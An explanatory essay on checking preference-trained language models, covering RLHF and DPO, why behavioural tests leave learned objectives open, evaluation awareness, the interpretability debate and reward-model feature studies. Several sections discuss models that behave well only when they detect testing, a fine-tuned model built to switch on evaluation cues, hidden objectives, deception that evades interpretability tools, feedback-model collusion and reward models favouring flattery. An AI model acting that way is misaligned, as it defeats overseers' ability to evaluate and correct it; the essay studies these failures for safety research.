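# Interpretability and formal methods as checks on preference-trained models

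## What does preference training teach a model, and what does it leave unknown?

Preference training adjusts a language model to produce outputs that people, or a model standing in for them, prefer. Developers apply it after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. Most chat assistants in use today have gone through preference training. The training uses limited evidence, mainly judgments about which of two answers is better. These judgments change the model's behavior but don't show what it has learned.

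Two other lines of research, interpretability and formal methods, examine the finished model. Interpretability explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Formal methods use mathematics to prove whether a system satisfies a precisely stated property. One argument is that both check the result of preference training and so do not compete with it. How much there is to check depends on what preference training does and does not determine about the model.

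### From comparisons to a trained model

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares how two large models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Both named George W. Bush. Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had only been pretrained, went on to produce text about governors and senators and fragments of web pages, while Tülu 3 405B, which had also been through preference training and other later stages, gave his name and dates of office in two sentences. Lambert says preference training mostly teaches style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, with a smaller gain in ability. Developers now combine it with instruction tuning, which teaches a model to respond in a question-and-answer format, and with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can verify.

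The classic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI used it to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors also ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt, and each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model, which assigns a single score to an answer given its prompt. Finally, the language model generated answers to further prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

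Getting from choices to scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. If $r(x,A)$ is the score of answer $A$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a person prefers $A$ to $B$ is

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Equal scores predict an even split, a difference of 1 predicts a 73% preference for the higher-scoring answer, and a difference of 2 predicts 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives each choice. The loss on a comparison is 0.31 when the chosen answer scores one point above the other, and 1.31 when it scores one point below.

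The people who provide the scores often disagree. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time (the similarity to the 73% above is a coincidence). Ouyang and colleagues also trained reward models on the choices of some groups of labelers. The models predicted those labelers' choices with 72.4% accuracy, and the choices of a group left out of training with 69.6%.

With a reward model in hand, developers look for the language model $\pi$ that maximises

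$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The first term is the average reward of the answers $y$ that $\pi$ gives. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The KL divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to every answer, and it grows as they diverge; $\beta$ sets how heavily divergence is penalised. The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained on answers like those the starting model gives. Its scores are unreliable for very different answers, and hard optimisation tends to find answers that score well without being good.

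This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The ideal trained model takes the starting model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often and one of them scores a point higher. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model favours the higher-scoring answer 73 to 27. With $\beta = 0.1$, it favours it about 22,000 to 1, even if the extra point is an error in the reward model. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that, in general, the gap between training on a learned reward and training on an ideal one grows with the error in the learned reward and with a weaker penalty (a smaller $\beta$). Real algorithms only approximate the exact solution, and in the paper's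 experiments two common ones, PPO and GRPO, fell well short of it.

Two popular variants change different parts of this recipe. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) drops the separate reward model. It rearranges the exact solution to express the reward as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so the comparisons can train the language model directly, by raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The reward remains implicit in the model's probabilities. Constitutional training instead changes who makes the comparisons. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), people wrote a list of principles, a model used them to criticise and revise its own answers, and the researchers trained it on the revisions. A model then judged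 pairs of answers, and those judgments trained the preference model that supplied the reward. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* presents this as giving a model explicit values, which are easier to understand and adjust than values left implicit in large-scale human feedback. That is true of the written document, but it doesn't establish what the model learned from it, and the reinforcement learning phase still trains on comparisons.

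### Two rules that fit the same comparisons

Suppose a developer wants correct answers and collects 100 comparisons. In each one, a labeler picks a correct answer over a wrong one. The correct answer also happens to be the more confident one every time, while the wrong one hedges.

Suppose one candidate rule for the reward model, "reward correctness", gives an answer one point for being right, and another, "reward confidence", gives it one point for sounding sure. Under either rule, the chosen answer leads by one point in all 100 comparisons, so both rules assign the labeler's choice a probability of 73% and have a loss of 0.31 on each comparison. A blend that gives half a point for each quality fits just as well. Another thousand comparisons of the same kind would not distinguish between these rules.

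The rules predict different preferences between a hesitant correct answer and a confident wrong one, a comparison that the data did not contain. "Reward correctness" predicts that the correct answer will be preferred 73% of the time, and "reward confidence" predicts 27%. If the starting model gives both answers equally often and the developer optimises with $\beta = 0.1$, the first rule produces a model that almost always gives the correct answer, and the second produces one that almost never does.

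Some ambiguity in the reward is harmless. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding a constant to the score of every answer to a given prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best trained model. Other ambiguity can change which behaviour is best, and more data may not remove it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which reward functions a given kind of data cannot separate, and several can often fit equally well even in the limit of infinite data. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives an example using a small decision problem, assuming that people judge short stretches of behaviour by adding up the rewards in them. Two versions of the problem produce identical preferences, even with every comparison included and no noise, yet the best action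 from the same starting point differs.

Real preference data is messier than the 100 comparisons, and usually more informative. Some confident answers will be wrong, some labelers will notice, and their choices will fit "reward correctness" better. But a comparison can distinguish two rules only if they favor different answers, and it helps only if the labeler can tell which answer is right. A labeler who misses a confident error adds evidence for the wrong rule.

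### Intended, rewarded, learned

"What the model was trained to do" can mean what the developer intended, what the reward model scored highly, or what the language model learned. In the example, the developer intended correct answers, but the reward model may have favored confident ones. The language model learned some internal procedure that earned high scores on the training prompts. Because training scores only a limited set of answers, that procedure can also differ from the reward model's rule, even if the reward model is perfect.

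InstructGPT is an example of each gap. During training, Ouyang and colleagues had labelers put helpfulness to the user first where it conflicted with other criteria. For the final evaluations, they asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because the team really cared about those. The researchers therefore knew that the reward signal differed from their intention. They also wanted to measure honesty, which means comparing a model's statements with its beliefs. They couldn't do this because the model was "a big black box", so they measured whether its statements were true. On a standard test, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. Several different internal procedures could have produced that improvement.

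A developer can look for differences between what they intended and what training rewards by studying the comparisons and the reward model, for instance by checking how the reward model scores correct answers that sound hesitant. To find out what the language model learned, the developer needs evidence about the language model itself.

### Why passing tests leaves the learned rule open

The natural source of such evidence is the model's behaviour. Testing the model on questions where the confident answer is wrong would distinguish the two rules in the example. But thinking of that test is difficult because every test suite is finite and testers have to guess which variables matter.

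A worse difficulty arises when the model's behaviour depends on signs that it is being tested. A theorem from 2026 makes this precise under the name of normative indistinguishability: different hypotheses about what a model is aligned to can predict exactly the same observations for an evaluator who sees only its behaviour. The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The evaluator observes behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
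- The model can condition its behaviour on some observable cue that correlates with being evaluated.
- Among the possible hypotheses are at least two that agree on everything the evaluator observes and disagree elsewhere.

Therefore, no behavioural test confined to those situations can determine which of the two hypotheses is true. The proof is short because the third assumption already contains most of the conclusion. The important question is whether the assumptions describe real models.

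A toy simulation shows how a correlation between a visual cue and testing can be enough to make an agent pass tests and fail in deployment, without any intention to deceive. The agent has to cross a grid with lava on it. Blue guardrails always line the safe route in the test layouts, but appear only half the time in deployment. One agent avoids lava whether or not there are guardrails. Another follows the safe path when it detects dense guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut to save steps. In 100,000 test episodes each, the careful agent failed 9 times and the cue-following agent 8 times. In 100,000 deployment episodes each, the careful agent failed 24 times and the cue-following agent 48,381 times.

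The researchers who proved the theorem also built a language model of this type. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, to output one label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced deployment. It switched correctly every time on new prompts. When the researchers reworded the announcements, however, it gave the right label in only 459 of 2,880 cases and no valid label in two thirds of the cases, so the learned behavior depended closely on the exact wording. The experiment proves that such models can exist and that about 1,500 training examples are enough to make one. It is weak evidence about ordinary preference training, because the researchers rewarded the switch directly. It leaves open whether training that never rewards a switch would produce one.

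Better evidence supports the assumption that models can pick up on the cue. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) traces the term "evaluation awareness" to Needham and colleagues, who showed in 2025 that leading models can distinguish transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of ordinary use. It also lists later reports of the same ability in both open and proprietary models. One outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a leading model because the model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable. The ability to recognise tests does not by itself show that a model behaves worse outside them.

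The theorem comes with a bound on how much the model's behaviour can change between test and use. Suppose the two are equally likely beforehand, and let $I$ be the information, in natural-log units, that the model's observations carry about which one it is in. The probability of any kind of action can then differ between them by at most $\sqrt{2I}$, which is 10 percentage points when $I = 0.005$. If the model can always tell, $I$ is about 0.69 and the bound rules nothing out. Testers can therefore tighten the bound by making tests resemble real use, but not by adding more tests that the model can recognise.

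Behavioural tests are still valuable because they rule out every hypothesis that predicted failure, and passing them is no reason to suspect a model. However, they cannot shift the odds between two hypotheses that both predicted a pass. The theorem also assigns no probability to the bad hypothesis. Someone who has good reasons, from outside the tests, to think that preference training rarely produces cue-dependent behaviour can therefore accept the whole argument and not be very worried.

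### Evidence from inside the model, and proof

Another source is the model's interior. As a language model processes an input, it computes, layer by layer, a long series of intermediate numbers called *activations*. These change with every input, whereas the model's *weights*, the numbers set during training, stay the same.

A tester with *black-box* access can only send inputs and read outputs. *White-box* access also includes the weights or activations. The indistinguishability theorem is about black-box evidence. Two models that behave identically in every test may still compute their answers differently, and researchers could then use the activations to tell them apart if they know how to read the difference.

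*Interpretability* research tries to work out what a model has learned by examining its internals. In the running example, a researcher might look for one pattern in the activations that tracks whether an answer is correct and another that tracks how confident it sounds, then alter each pattern to see which change affects the model's choice. Altering the patterns matters because a model can represent correctness without acting on it. Research on evaluation awareness already uses this kind of intervention. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that Hua and colleagues altered a model's activations and found that its outputs moved towards those it gives in deployment. It is harder to say how far such methods can recover a learned objective in general.

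*Formal methods* aim to prove that a property holds for every input in a stated range, whereas a test suite checks only some inputs. The property has to be written down exactly, as a *specification*. "The sum it outputs equals the sum of the two inputs" could be the core of a specification, but "the answer is helpful" is too imprecise. This is a problem for anyone hoping to verify a preference-trained model. As Lambert explains, developers collect preference data because they lack a precise function that captures what people like.

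## What does it mean to say that checking methods complement training methods?

The claim that interpretability and formal methods complement preference training rests on three premises and a conclusion:

1. Preference training shapes a model's behaviour by making some outputs more likely than others.
2. Behaviour underdetermines what the model learned, because different internal procedures can give the same outputs on every prompt that testers try.
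3. Interpretability and formal methods supply some of the evidence that behaviour leaves out.
4. Training and checking therefore do different jobs, and doing one well doesn't remove the need for the other.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. The indistinguishability theorem and the reward rules that fit the same comparisons support the second. Most of the disagreement is about the third. A developer can check a model's internals and learn nothing that behavioural tests hadn't already shown, or learn something new so rarely that the effort would have been better spent elsewhere. The conclusion is also limited, because a company that agrees training and checking do different jobs must still decide which one to assign its next researcher to.

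### How much should interpretability deliver?

The argument predates today's chat assistants. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, an account from 2019, describes the views Olah held while leading an interpretability team at OpenAI, before he co-founded Anthropic. He compared interpretability to a mulligan, a second try at a golf shot. Before deploying a system, developers use every tool they have to see what it learned. If it has learned a dangerous stand-in for the intended goal, they throw it out and train again. According to the account, this works as long as the system isn't actively trying to deceive the tools. Olah distinguished the mulligan from two more ambitious uses of interpretability, which were designing systems deliberately from an understanding of why they work and giving a model feedback during training on how it reached its answers.

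Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the most hopeful version of the checking argument in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He wants a "brain scan" that would very probably reveal a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. Developers would alternate it with training, much as a doctor takes an MRI, prescribes a drug and takes another MRI to see whether the drug is working. He bet strongly that interpretability would reach this point within 5 to 10 years, and said Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

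He wants to look inside a model because deception makes its behaviour unreliable evidence. Asking a model whether it is deceptive is, he writes, a bit like asking someone whether they are a terrorist, because you might learn something from the answer but couldn't rely on it. He also compares preference training to a training set and interpretability to a test set. Machine-learning developers test a model on separate data because it can do well on the examples it was fitted to without having learned anything general, and adding training examples doesn't replace that test. The comparison holds only while developers keep interpretability results out of training.

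Amodei was describing a goal. Anthropic's researchers had found over 30 million features (patterns in the activations that match a recognisable concept) in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. He thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million would be about 3% of them. He also said that interpretability isn't the only way to reduce risk.

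In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (May 2025), Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, expects less from interpretability than Amodei does. Nanda used to believe that it was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. He now thinks that neither interpretability nor behavioural testing will provide such safeguards for superintelligent systems without a breakthrough. By "highly reliable" he means something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He wrote the post to refute the claim that interpretability is the only reliable path, and edited it after noticing that Amodei hadn't quite made that claim. Both men treat interpretability as one tool among several, but they disagree about how far anyone will be able to trust it.

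Nanda's first doubts are about the interpretability tools. Models seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, which researchers call superposition. The methods for untangling these concepts leave part of the model's activity unexplained, and researchers can misread what they find. They have no known account of what a large model computes to check their findings against, so it's hard to tell how much they have understood. Models also seem to contain many messy special cases and half-learned habits alongside their tidier mechanisms. Nanda guesses that important abilities, including deception, are in the tidier mechanisms, but he can't be sure. Most of the best results come from toy models or older language models, and a clever enough model might learn to arrange its computations so that a particular tool can't read them.

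Finding a mechanism for deception gives researchers evidence of deception, but it is also hard to prove that a model has no such mechanism, because they may have missed it. Nanda asks whether they would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model before they could tell.

A check for hidden objectives can provide much stronger evidence when it flags a model than when it doesn't. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden objective, and the check detects half of all hidden objectives but wrongly flags 1% of models without one. If it flags the model, the probability of a hidden objective rises to about 85%, but if it doesn't, the probability falls only to about 5%. A check that detected 99% of hidden objectives would lower the probability to about 0.1%, but researchers can't know a check is that good without knowing how many hidden objectives it misses. They can measure this on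 models in which they planted an objective, though a planted objective may be easier or harder to find than one that training produced by accident.

Commenters on Nanda's post debated whether understanding 99.9% of a model would be enough. One suggested that developers could then run only the part they understood, which would exclude any deceptive mechanism in the rest. Another agreed in principle, but estimated that existing explanations cover roughly 20–50% of the tiny parts of models they address. The first commenter's idea is a good answer to Nanda in principle, but developers are far from being able to apply it to a large model.

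Nanda recommends building a portfolio of imperfect defences rather than seeking near-certainty. Probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, take little enough compute to run while the model is in use. When a probe flags a possible problem, it could trigger a check that takes more compute, such as having a second model read the first one's written reasoning. Researchers could also alter a model's activations during a test so that it treats the test as ordinary use. When a model behaves strangely, interpretability could suggest explanations for other methods to check. Many of these uses don't require a complete understanding of the model. Nanda expects them to help most with powerful systems that fall short of superintelligence, but even there he wouldn't make interpretability his first choice because he thinks monitoring a model's written reasoning offers easier gains.

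Nanda has since moved further from the ambitious version. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with him, reports that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Nanda's team had turned from complete reverse-engineering to safety problems on which it can measure progress. The team still sees value in working on model internals because they offer tools with different strengths and failure modes from standard machine learning.

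A third version would use interpretability in design and training as well as in checking. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding*, argue that it should be a design principle for alignment, "not an auxiliary diagnostic tool". They call it a "natural complement to RLHF" and propose examining preference-trained models for deceptive reasoning or reward-exploiting circuits that behavioural tests have missed. They also want it to inform the model's architecture and training objectives from the start, for example by favouring modular or sparse networks that people can read more easily.

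This is hard to reconcile with the argument's conclusion. Once interpretability helps to set the training objective, it is part of training, and a developer can no longer treat it as a separate source of evidence without some care. The practical case is also thin. This is a position paper with no experiments of its own. It rates interpretability above RLHF for scalability in its comparison table, but says elsewhere that the tools are not yet feasible for the largest models and that developers often prefer RLHF because it scales. The authors think that readable designs need not reduce performance. Google DeepMind's team saw some progress on such designs but no sign that they would become efficient enough for the most capable models.

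### When does a second check add anything?

Nanda argues that an unreliable check is still worth having if it carries some signal and its errors aren't correlated with those of the other checks. Suppose that a developer has 100 faults to find. Behavioural tests miss 20 of them, and an internal check misses 50. What matters to the developer is how many faults get past both:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{tests miss}) \times P(\text{internal check misses} \mid \text{tests miss})$$

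If the errors are independent, the internal check misses half of the 20 faults that the tests missed, just as it misses half of all faults, so 10 remain undetected. If the errors overlap completely, the internal check misses all 20 and adds nothing. In the best case, the 50 faults that the internal check misses are all among the 80 that the tests catch, so the two checks together catch every fault.

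So the internal check's added value depends on its miss rate on the 20 faults that got past the tests, not on its overall miss rate of 50%. This means a weaker check can be more useful. For example, a second set of behavioural tests might also miss only 20 faults, but 18 of them might be the same ones the first set missed. Adding it would leave 18 faults undetected, while adding the independent internal check would leave 10, even though the internal check misses far more overall.

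Correlated failures matter more as the number of safeguards grows. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but once in ten cases if their failures are perfectly correlated, so that nine of the safeguards add no protection. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique whose failures are uncorrelated with those of other techniques to one that fails less often.

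Dung and Mai then ask which techniques are likely to fail together, assessing seven techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. RLHF is vulnerable to five of the conditions. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback is vulnerable to the same five, and also to collusion between the model that gives feedback and the model in training. Representation engineering, which finds patterns in a model's activations for concepts such as honesty and then strengthens or weakens them, is vulnerable to only two. They take this as tentative support for Nanda's view of interpretability as one layer among several.

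Representation engineering has two weak points, and RLHF shares both. A model may become deceptive early in its development, before anyone applies the technique, or it may generalise from alignment training in a dangerous way. Representation engineering therefore adds most to RLHF on other problems, such as sudden jumps in capability or tasks that people find hard to judge, and least on a model that behaves well in training and badly elsewhere, which is the case that makes people want to look inside models.

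Dung and Mai worry about generalisation mainly because training with representation engineering could teach a model to deceive more effectively. A check that only reads the activations might avoid that problem, but it would still face a model that learned to deceive early. Their table covers only ways of changing models, because they left evaluations and monitoring out of the analysis. They also call the table exploratory, and it consists of reasoned judgments, so it can't be used to estimate a miss rate.

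Proofs complement tests well when there are too many inputs to try, but they help little when the fault is poorly defined. Dung and Mai note that a formal definition of safety can be too narrow to rule out a catastrophe. If a developer overlooks the same kind of harm in both the labelers' instructions and the specification, the training, the tests and the proof will all miss it.

Anthropic faced the overlap question in 2026. In February it set a goal of using interpretability in a way that "produces meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". This restates the third premise as a target. The company had only moderate confidence in the interpretability parts of its plan for assessing models, but high confidence in the rest. The goal also included a new review of training data and rewards, to look for conflicts with Claude's constitution. According to an October update in Anthropic's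 *Previous goals* (2026), the new review "surfaced nothing beyond" what existing reviews were already catching, and the company stopped running it routinely.

We would expect to see that if the overlap were complete, but also if the existing reviews had caught nearly everything. We could tell which is true by planting some conflicts in the data and seeing which reviews catch them.

The same difficulty applies to the interpretability part of the goal. Anthropic says that interpretability has become an important part of its alignment assessments, and that all recent system cards, the reports it publishes about its models, include interpretability evidence. This shows that the company uses the methods, but not what they add. To find that out, it would need to try them on faults that its behavioural tests miss. The obvious source of such faults is model organisms, which are models that researchers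 have deliberately trained to have a known fault. Anthropic did test its alignment arguments on model organisms, but less extensively than it had intended.

### Complements can still compete for a budget

Even a check with independent errors takes resources. Two activities are *complements in use* if each is worth more when people do more of the other. They *compete for inputs* if they draw on the same limited people, compute or money. Training and checking can be complements in use and still compete for inputs.

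Suppose we divide 10 units of resources between preference training ($T$) and checking ($V$), and the resulting safety value is $S = T \times V$. The table compares this rule with $S = 2T + V$, under which the two contributions add up. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has estimated the real ones.

| Training (T) | Checking (V) | S = T × V | S = 2T + V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
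| 9 | 1 | 9 | 19 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 | 18 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 15 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 14 |

Under the product rule, an extra unit of checking raises $S$ by the number of units of training, $T$. It adds 9 when $T = 9$ and 5 when $T = 5$, so the two are complements throughout. But adding a unit of checking means giving up a unit of training. Moving from (9,1) to (8,2) raises $S$ from 9 to 16, because a lot of training was going almost unchecked, while moving from (5,5) to (4,6) lowers it from 25 to 24. Training and checking are equally complementary in both cases, so complementarity alone doesn't show that more effort should go to checking.

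Under the adding rule, a unit of training is always worth 2 and a unit of checking is always worth 1, so the whole budget should go to training, even though checking does some good.

The answer changes when checking and training have separate budgets. Suppose a foundation's grant can pay only for checks, and it raises $V$ from 1 to 2 while $T$ stays at 9. The result rises from 9 to 18 under the product rule, and even under the adding rule it rises from 19 to 20. Nobody has to show that checking is a better use of the money than training, because the grant could not have paid for training. Some academic research may be in a similar position. Amodei recommends interpretability to academics partly because they can study much of it without the huge computing resources needed to train frontier models.

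Which rule is closer to the truth depends on what the check is for. If its purpose is to catch whatever training got wrong, better training makes it less valuable. Suppose that a trained model has a 20% chance of a serious fault, and a check finds half of such faults in time to fix them. The check then removes 10 percentage points of risk. If better training cuts the chance of a fault to 4%, the same check removes only 2 points. Here training and checking are partial substitutes, even though they do different jobs and their errors are independent. The same is generally true of the layers in a defence-in-depth strategy, where each layer has less left to catch as the others improve.

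The product rule applies better when a check is meant to establish that a model is fit to use. Amodei says that companies keep AI out of many high-stakes financial and safety-critical settings because they can't set firm limits on its behaviour. In such settings, a sound model is useful only if someone can show that it is sound. Suppose that half of the models a developer trains are sound, and that checks can establish this for 20% of the sound ones. The developer can then use 10% of its models. Doubling the 20% to 40% would add another 10 percentage points, or 16 if 80% of the models were sound. Better training therefore makes better checks more valuable, and vice versa.

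Even then, complementarity doesn't determine how to divide a shared budget. Take $S = 2T + V + TV/10$, which is the adding rule with a small bonus for doing both. Training and checking are complements under this rule, since each raises the value of the other. But the best division still gives all 10 units to training, for a value of 20. Moving one unit to checking lowers the value to 19.9, and an even split lowers it to 17.5, because the bonus is too small to offset the loss from less training.

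The most serious critics of interpretability can be read as making a claim of this sort. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a 2023 essay, argues that whatever you want to do with interpretability, you could probably do better without it. A commenter on Nanda's post agreed with most of it, but pointed out that besides finding a deceptive model, a developer may need to convince other people that the model is deceptive, or to deploy it safely while knowing that it is. The commenter wrote that interpretability doesn't obviously help with either, which makes it "a worse target for research effort". You can accept all three premises and still agree with this conclusion.

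Its practitioners make similar judgments about their own tools. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which try to break a model's activations into separate, readable features. The team still considers them powerful for discovering things nobody thought to look for. But when researchers already knew what they wanted to study, they usually did better by building a dataset for it. The team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority because they "didn't seem useful enough to justify the field's levels of investment".

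A project can also lose out on resources without anyone doubting its value. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) records that in May the company postponed the first phase of a prototype for working under extreme security, from 15 May to 30 September. It wanted the resources for a broad set of security improvements that would protect the same models and that it expected to do more for safety in the meantime.

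## How can researchers recover what preference training taught a model?

To find out what a model learned, some researchers read its activations. Others look for a reward function that would explain its outputs. Both groups describe their work as uncovering a model's objectives, but only reading activations is interpretability. Fitting a reward function to outputs is statistical inference from behaviour, so it can't distinguish between objectives that produce the same outputs.

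### Breaking activations into features

A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that tries to undo superposition, the spreading of each concept over many neurons. Researchers train it on the activations from one layer of a model, without changing the model itself. Given a list of activations $h$, the autoencoder computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

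The encoder turns $h$ into a longer list $z$, with one number for each feature. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or active to some degree. The decoder then builds an approximate copy $\hat{h}$ by adding up a fixed direction for each feature, multiplied by how active that feature is. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and offsets $b$ to minimise

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

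The first term measures how badly the copy matches the original. The second adds up the features' activity, which pushes most features to zero on any piece of text. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer active features to interpret but usually makes the copy worse. The autoencoder in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) has 16,384 features for one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, or about four for every number in the activations.

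This loss doesn't measure meaning, so a person or another language model has to look at the texts on which a feature is most active and guess what it represents. Researchers can then remove the feature by subtracting its contribution from $h$, let the rest of the network run, and see what changes. They can't do this with any part of $h$ that the autoencoder failed to copy.

### What raises a reward model's score?

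Reward models suit this method because they output a single number, which makes a feature's effect easy to measure. In *Early experiments in reward model interpretation*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues tried it on rewards that two small models, Pythia-70m and Pythia-410m, learned during RLHF.

In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Logan Riggs studied an open-source reward model with about 7 billion parameters. Jannik Brinkmann had trained autoencoders on six of its layers, each with about 32,000 features. Removing every feature individually would have taken too much compute, so Riggs first estimated their effects with attribution patching. This method approximates the change in reward from the slope of the reward with respect to each feature. Riggs then removed the top 300 features one at a time and measured the actual change in reward.

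Some of the features that affected the score had little to do with the quality of the answer. One was active on "I don't know", and removing it raised an answer's score from 4.79 to 6.02. Others lowered the score of answers containing web addresses. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score. So did telling the user that they were right and the assistant was wrong, on simple factual questions such as who wrote *Huckleberry Finn*. Removing three features related to this last effect lowered the score, but explained only part of the effect. Riggs also found many features that seemed to fit the goal of helpfulness, such as staying on topic. The search covered only 2,000 of about 155,000 comparisons, those with the largest differences in reward.

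A commenter on the post found a likely source of the penalty on web addresses by counting strings in the training data. "https://" appeared only in the rejected answer in 940 comparisons and only in the preferred answer in 199. A rule that penalises links would therefore pick the preferred answer in about 83% of these cases, even if the labelers rejected the answers with links for another reason, such as the links being fake.

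Another commenter asked whether Riggs could have found the same quirks by reading high-scoring answers and editing them, as developers already do to find biases such as a preference for long answers. Riggs thought features would help isolate what an edit changes, since shortening an answer might also remove its final full stop, which affects the score too. That is plausible, but Riggs didn't compare the two methods. The experiment shows that features can reveal quirks in a reward model, but it didn't test whether they reveal any that ordinary tests would miss.

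Riggs intervened on the features, which is less risky than only looking for features that are more active on high-reward text. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* uses 1,000 samples of high-reward reasoning and 1,000 of low-reward reasoning, and the high-reward samples are also longer. A feature that is more active on them could track good reasoning, length, or whether the solution is finished. Removing the feature would show whether it affects the score, but not which of these it represents.

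Controlled pairs of responses help researchers recover what preference training taught a model. *SteerRM* (2026) uses pairs that differ in format or style, finds the features that respond to the difference, and suppresses them while the reward model scores answers. *SAFER* (2025) looks for safety features in a reward model and tests them by using them to poison or clean preference data. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a sparse autoencoder into the reward model, so people can trace each score to a small number of features.

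Researchers can also examine the comparisons before training. *What's In My Human Feedback?* applies sparse autoencoders to seven preference datasets and separates the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express. The earlier comparisons couldn't measure a preference between correctness and confidence, because the correct answer was always the confident one.

### Comparing a model before and after training

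The reward model's features show what training rewards, but the language model may have learned something else. Researchers can check by comparing the language model's internals before and after training.

In an early study of this kind, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Lee and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to make GPT-2 less toxic. The weights hardly changed, and every set of parameters had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, where 1 means exactly the same direction. The neurons that promoted toxic words were still there, and activating them could still produce toxic text. Lee and colleagues concluded that many small changes had together steered the model's activations away from those neurons.

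Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested how much of DPO's reduction in toxicity comes from quieter toxic neurons. For each of four models, they identified the 256 neurons whose outputs aligned best with a direction in the activations that distinguishes toxic from non-toxic text. They then set those neurons in the pre-DPO model to their average values after DPO and changed nothing else. If quieter toxic neurons fully explained the reduction, toxicity should have fallen as far as it did under DPO. The table gives toxicity scores on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text.

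| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | Only toxic neurons changed | Four groups of neurons changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons account for 24% of the reduction in GPT-2 Medium, the model closest to the original study, but only about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. The rest came from small shifts across the network. After DPO, neurons that push towards toxicity became less active and those that push away from it more active. Yang and colleagues sorted these neurons into four groups, and changing all four reproduced most or all of DPO's effect. This explanation is better but much less tidy, since between 52% and 58% of all neurons moved away from toxicity and most of the others moved towards it.

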